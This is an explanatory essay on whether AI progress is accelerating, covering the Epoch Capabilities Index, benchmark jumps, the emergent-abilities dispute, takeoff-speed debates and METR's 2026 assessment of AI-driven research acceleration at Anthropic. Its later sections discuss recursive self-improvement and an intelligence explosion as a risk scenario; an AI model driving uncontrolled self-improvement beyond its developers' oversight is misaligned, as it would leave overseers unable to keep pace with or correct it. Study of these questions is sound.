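The Epoch Capabilities Index is the broadest record of progress in language models. Epoch AI reports that the top score on the index rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, and warns that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete with a 50 percent success rate, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Epoch AI found that growth in this length also sped up, by 40 percent, in October 2024.

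Epoch AI links the faster progress to reasoning models, which write out many steps before answering, and to heavier use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, five months after the estimated break in the index. Either the estimate is a little early or something else had already begun to speed up progress.

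Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the change more carefully. It fitted eight kinds of curve, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to the early part of four records and compared how well each predicted the later part. Three of the records showed a clear acceleration: the index, METR's task lengths and a combined mathematics score. Two separate straight lines fitted these best, one for reasoning models and one for the others. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact shape is uncertain.

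The fourth record, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Its tests allow a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not aimed their recent training at that kind of work. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes an acceleration hard to detect. The three records that showed acceleration consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Progress on tasks without checkable answers may not have accelerated as much.

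AI Impacts' formula gives the size of the step that reasoning models brought. In the scores that Epoch AI publishes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 130 in June 2024, and OpenAI's o1-mini reached 136.6 in September. At the old pace of 8 points a year, o1-mini was

(136.6 − 130) ÷ 8 − 0.23 ≈ 0.6 years

early. The full o1 model, with 142.7 in December, was a little over a year early against the same starting point. A ten-year jump would have taken at least 80 points, and the index has risen only about 41 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, in September 2026. The index could therefore hardly have contained a jump by this definition.

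Since September 2024 the leading score has risen in a straight line at about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models that don't reason. This trend calls for some caution, because people write new benchmarks with the current models in mind. *General capability* makes this point about the 2024 acceleration in particular.

### Why scores leap when ability does not

Progress on individual benchmarks looks far less steady. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5 percent at its release in July 2025 to 97.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, as QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle environments that people can all solve, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the benchmark, reported a best score of 0.5 percent at its release in March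 2026 and, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a score of 62.7 percent for Astra that September.

A score that cannot go below 0 or above 100 percent will rise slowly, then fast, then slowly again, even if ability rises at a constant rate. The formula behind the Epoch index shows how fast the middle part can be. The table starts a benchmark at 5 percent, lets ability rise 14 points a year, and uses the slopes of the two benchmarks from the previous section:

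| Time | Score with a slope of 0.08 (WeirdML) | Score with a slope of 0.21 (ARC-AGI) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 5% |
| 6 months | 8% | 19% |
| 1 year | 14% | 50% |
| 18 months | 22% | 81% |
| 2 years | 33% | 95% |

Nothing sudden happens to ability in either column.

Bounded scores explain some real leaps better than others. Rearranging the formula gives a quantity that rises in a straight line with ability:

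ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = slope × (ability − difficulty)

The leading model scored about 147.5 on the index in July 2025, and Astra scores 167, according to Epoch AI's page on Astra. With the steeper slope, a gain of 19.5 points should raise a score from 5 to about 76 percent. The observed 97.6 percent would need a slope of 0.34, which is steep but not absurd. The comparison is also rough because Epoch AI corrected the problem set in June 2026, after finding errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems, so some answers marked wrong before then may have been correct.

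ARC-AGI-3 is harder to explain this way. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5 percent on the test and 155 on the index. With a slope of 0.21, a 12-point rise in the index should have brought the test score to about 6 percent. Reaching 62.7 percent takes a slope of 0.48. Developers may have trained on similar puzzles after the test was released, or the test may depend on a skill that improved much faster than the index did.

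Scores depend on the harness, the software that presents a task to a model and carries out its moves. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the ARC Prize Foundation's standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike. On the same day, it scored 99.9 percent with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task. On the straight-line scale above, changing the harness added 6.4 units, slightly more than the 5.8 units between Claude Opus 4.6 and Astra. (The scale exaggerates differences this close to 100 percent, since a score of 99 percent would be 2.3 units lower.) Comparing the March score with the 99.9 percent would therefore count the change of harness as progress.

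### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers debated a version of this question in 2022 and 2023. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, small versions of GPT-3 got almost every arithmetic problem wrong, but accuracy rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters.

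Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the sharpness came from the scoring. Many tests give credit only if every symbol of an answer is right. If each of L symbols is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a fully correct answer is

p^L

The same formula applies to a long task in which any mistaken step ruins the result. The table halves the error rate again and again, which is about as smooth as progress can be:

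| Error rate per step | Accuracy per step | Success on a 100-step task | Longest task done half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 96% | 2% | 17 steps |
| 2% | 98% | 13% | 34 steps |
| 1% | 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 61% | 138 steps |
| 0.25% | 99.75% | 78% | 277 steps |

Accuracy per step looks almost flat, success on the long task seems to appear suddenly, and the longest task doubles in length with each row, so a chart of each column would give a different impression of the same model. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct sums, the sudden rise became gradual. They also found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities claimed on one large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

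Their critics accepted much of this but questioned how much it settled. Wei answered that for many tasks people want the exact answer, since a sum that is nearly right is still wrong. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On several tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until prediction error fell below a certain value, even with scoring rules that give partial credit. So scoring explains many sudden rises but perhaps not all. And where a user needs the whole task done, the useful result still arrives quickly, even if the underlying improvement is smooth.

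### Crossing a threshold

Sudden effects outside a test can arise in the same way. The clearest historical case is the first non-stop transatlantic flight in 1919, which AI Impacts measures as a 351-year jump in the speed of passenger travel.

Liners had been getting slightly faster for about 80 years, and companies competed for the record. Aeroplanes gained speed much more quickly, but could not compete until they could fly roughly 1,600 miles without landing. Grace points out that the Wright brothers' 1903 machine flew at about 30 miles an hour, which a liner first averaged in 1909. With enough range, it would have beaten the liners to that speed by only six years. Aeroplanes lacked the range until 1919, so all the speed they had gained since 1903 showed up in the record at once.

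In 1957 the first intercontinental missile produced another such jump, equal to about 500 years of progress at the earlier rate in the speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic. An unpowered projectile has to start at about 7,000 knots to get that far, so a missile with enough range was bound to be hundreds of years ahead of the trend in aircraft speeds. Grace observes that someone who followed rocket speeds could have predicted this jump. It could not have been predicted from the smooth trend in the speeds of ships and planes, which was the wrong metric to follow.

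A job that needs many skills could work the same way for AI. A system can't replace the person until it is adequate at its weakest skill, and by then it may be far better than the person at all the others. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can) gives the example of self-driving cars. By the time they are safe enough for every road, they may be far better than human drivers at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety would improve abruptly when they arrived. But the paper argues that new technology rarely has to replace people all at once. Drivers already use computers to navigate, so navigation will not improve suddenly when computers take over the driving. This works only for skills that can be separated. A human driver cannot use the quick reactions of a computer that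 steers badly.

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, doubts that thresholds produce jumps in anything people value. If a gun became a hundred times as useful once its bullets went just over 500 metres a second, makers whose guns reach only 100 metres a second would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to get there. If they succeeded, speed would jump, but value for money would hardly change. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern, since they were far more powerful than TNT but not clearly cheaper for the same explosive effect.

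Grace and her colleagues argue that large jumps are rare across technologies, and they found no argument strong enough to make AI an exception. Their later studies raised Grace's estimate of the chance of a jump somewhat. Large, robust jumps occurred about once per thousand years of record in each trend, which gives a single trend about a 1 percent chance of one in ten years. Someone who follows a hundred independent trends should therefore expect about one jump per decade. This base rate is also of little use for predicting acceleration. As AI Impacts acknowledges, a feedback loop in which each step is only slightly faster than the last would contain no jump by Grace's definition, but it could still change the world very quickly.

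Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, reaches a similar conclusion by considering competition. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that before anyone builds an AI with an enormous effect on the world, someone will have built a slightly worse one with a slightly smaller effect, because many people are trying and each improvement is profitable. He turned this into a testable prediction that world output will double within four years before it first doubles within one. This gradual path would still be extremely fast, with growth of about 19 percent a year before growth of 100 percent, compared with about 3 percent now.

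Christiano's argument depends on AI reaching the economy as it improves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the best-known advocate of a sudden transition, objected that regulation and slow adoption could keep economic output growing normally until very late. A company may also keep its best models to itself. In 2026, Anthropic had several unreleased models that were ahead of its public ones, so an outsider could see a smooth series of products and then a large step when one was released. Christiano's argument would still hold for the people building the models.

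### A method that uses existing compute better

If developers have far more compute than their methods can use well, one new idea could put all of it to use and make AI suddenly more capable. People in this debate call the unused potential a hardware overhang. AlexNet was a small example, since its makers trained it on two gaming graphics processors of a kind that had been on sale for some time.

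The size of the idea matters because the existing trend is so steep. At the rates in the previous section, more compute and better methods together are worth a 25-fold increase in compute each year (4.17 × 6). An idea that overnight made compute 1,000 times as effective would therefore bring

ln 1,000 ÷ ln 25 ≈ 2.1 years

of progress. A ten-year jump would take an idea worth nearly 100 trillion times the compute. But two years of progress arriving in a day would matter a great deal to anyone who had planned safety tests around the old schedule.

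Yudkowsky thinks an idea of this kind is likely because general intelligence may rest on a few insights. His main evidence is from evolution, since human brains are only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and have much the same structure, yet humans build rockets. If such a small change made such a large difference, a small change might also take AI systems from unimpressive to overwhelming.

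In response to the argument from human evolution, AI Impacts and Christiano both argue that natural selection did not favor scientific ability, so its results are weak evidence about a process aimed directly at useful abilities. If natural selection had favored those abilities, it might have produced chimpanzee-sized brains that could do what humans do, only somewhat less well. Some of the human advantage may also come from language and shared inventions rather than individual brains. AI Impacts adds that people have invented many simple things, mostly without large jumps. The reasoning models of 2024 are the nearest recent equivalent to a new insight, and they put the index about a year ahead.

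Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated Yudkowsky on this question in 2008. Hanson expects intelligence to consist of many useful tools and pieces of knowledge, which improve one at a time in many places. Companies copy and buy from one another, so he expects the gains to spread without any single project leaving the rest of the world behind. He does expect growth to speed up worldwide. He estimates that the world economy doubled about every thousand years under farming and about every 15 years under industry, and that another change of that size could make it double within weeks or months.

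AI's history since then has partly contradicted this. One general method, training a large network on a lot of text, beat most collections of specialised tools, and only a few companies can afford the largest runs. But the gaps between companies have stayed small. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 on Epoch AI's index, about 5 points behind the best public model. At 14 points a year, that is a lag of a little over four months.

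### When AI speeds up AI research

Computers have helped engineers design better computers for decades, and growth in computing has stayed roughly exponential. Hanson and others conclude that AI helping to design AI need not cause runaway growth either. AI Impacts argues that feedback loops in general are common, and that very few become fast and lasting enough to dominate everything else.

Yudkowsky's reply is that the old loop ran through human brains, which did not get any faster. In an essay of 1996, *Staring into the Singularity*, he imagined what would happen if the researchers themselves ran on the chips. If the first doubling of speed takes them two years, the next takes one year because they now think twice as fast, the one after takes six months, and so on. The series adds up to

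2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

Each doubling gets harder, but at the rate seen in chips, this would slow Yudkowsky's series only slightly. Bloom and colleagues found an 18-fold rise in research effort for chips, which comes to about 14 percent per doubling if it is spread over roughly 22 doublings (18^(1/22) ≈ 1.14). In Yudkowsky's scenario, research speed rises by 100 percent with each doubling, far more than the effort required.

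The better objection is that thinking does not speed up every part of the work. A chip design has to go through a factory, and a new process takes months of trial runs. By Amdahl's law, the parts that cannot go faster limit how much the whole process can speed up. This may be why faster computers did so little to speed up chip-making. They took over calculation and drafting, but the engineers' judgment and the factories remained as slow as before.

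In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky also used the first nuclear reactor to show how a loop can change character without warning. Enrico Fermi's team added layers of uranium and graphite one by one. Each layer raised k, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. While k is below 1, each neutron from outside leads to a total of

1 ÷ (1 − k)

neutrons, so 10 at k = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. Above 1, the reaction grows by itself. The team kept adding similar layers, and at a k of about 1.0006 the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. If AI's contribution to AI research works like k, a steady rise in it would have modest effects for a long time and then very large ones. Yudkowsky's example establishes that a smooth input can do this, but not that AI research has such a threshold or where it lies. Fermi could calculate his.

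Tom Davidson has tried to supply the missing numbers. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), he modelled the time between AI that could do a fifth of all mental work and AI that could do all of it, and gave even odds that it would take less than three years. With Daniel Eth at Forethought, a research organisation, he then asked in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* what would happen if AI did all AI research and the stock of chips stayed the same. The answer turns on r, the number of times software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles. Each doubling of software doubles the amount of AI research that the same chips can do, so each further doubling takes

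2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before it. If the first takes a year, the next ones take:

| r | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

Progress fades out when r is below 1 and accelerates when it is above 1. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply an r of about 5 for chips, so progress in chip design would have accelerated long ago if computers had done all the work and manufacturing had taken no time. Whether software progress accelerates therefore depends as much on the other limits as on r.

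Eth and Davidson examine two such limits. A fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments at once, and training each new model can take months. They think both would slow an acceleration without necessarily preventing it, because better algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs. Their critics doubt that more AI labor can replace experiments. If researchers already have more good ideas than chips to test them on, a million extra AI researchers would mostly wait for chips. It is hard to tell from historical data which view is right, because the number of researchers and the amount of compute grew together.

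### The evidence from Anthropic

The best test so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November after METR's staff had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It concludes that the company's models are improving at about twice their earlier pace. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that this did not come from faster growth in training compute, and attributes most of it to AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) puts AI's share at about 80 percent, a number METR considers very uncertain, and gives METR's range for the overall speed-up as 1.3 to 3 times.

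If METR is right, the pace of AI progress roughly doubled without a matching change in compute growth. This would be a trend break rather than a jump, and the early stages of a feedback loop would look the same.

Public scores give some independent support. On Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's best public model rose from 126.5 in February 2024 to 146.9 in September 2025, or about 13 points a year. Claude Fable 5 then reached 162.5 in June 2026, a rate of 22 points a year, which is 1.7 times as fast. If the period instead ends with Claude Opus 5 in July, which scored slightly lower, the rate is 1.4 times as fast. Some of the gain may be Anthropic catching up, because it was about 3 points behind OpenAI at the start of that period and ahead at the end. The leading score across all companies rose at about 14 points a year throughout.

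Much of the case therefore depends on models that the public cannot test. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see one step up, at Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace. The unreleased models raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He thinks this confirms what the companies had been saying, and he says a simple extrapolation suggests that full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI improves itself, could be less than a year away.

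In informal polls, employees with access to the company's best internal model reported working about 12 times as fast as they could without AI, a much larger speed-up than the measured effect. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, but they can be consistent with a much smaller overall gain. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, it has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, and by Amdahl's law a 12-fold speed-up on 46 percent of the work would be enough for that. The remaining 54 percent would limit any further gain unless AI took over that part too. Staff told METR that AI still mostly assists them and makes few contributions entirely by itself, but that there are signs of this changing soon.

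The index may overstate the change because it covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment more than they would with an ordinary study. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal, saying the details would show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of the conclusions and said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

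METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

METR found no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop the acceleration over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the eleven weeks.
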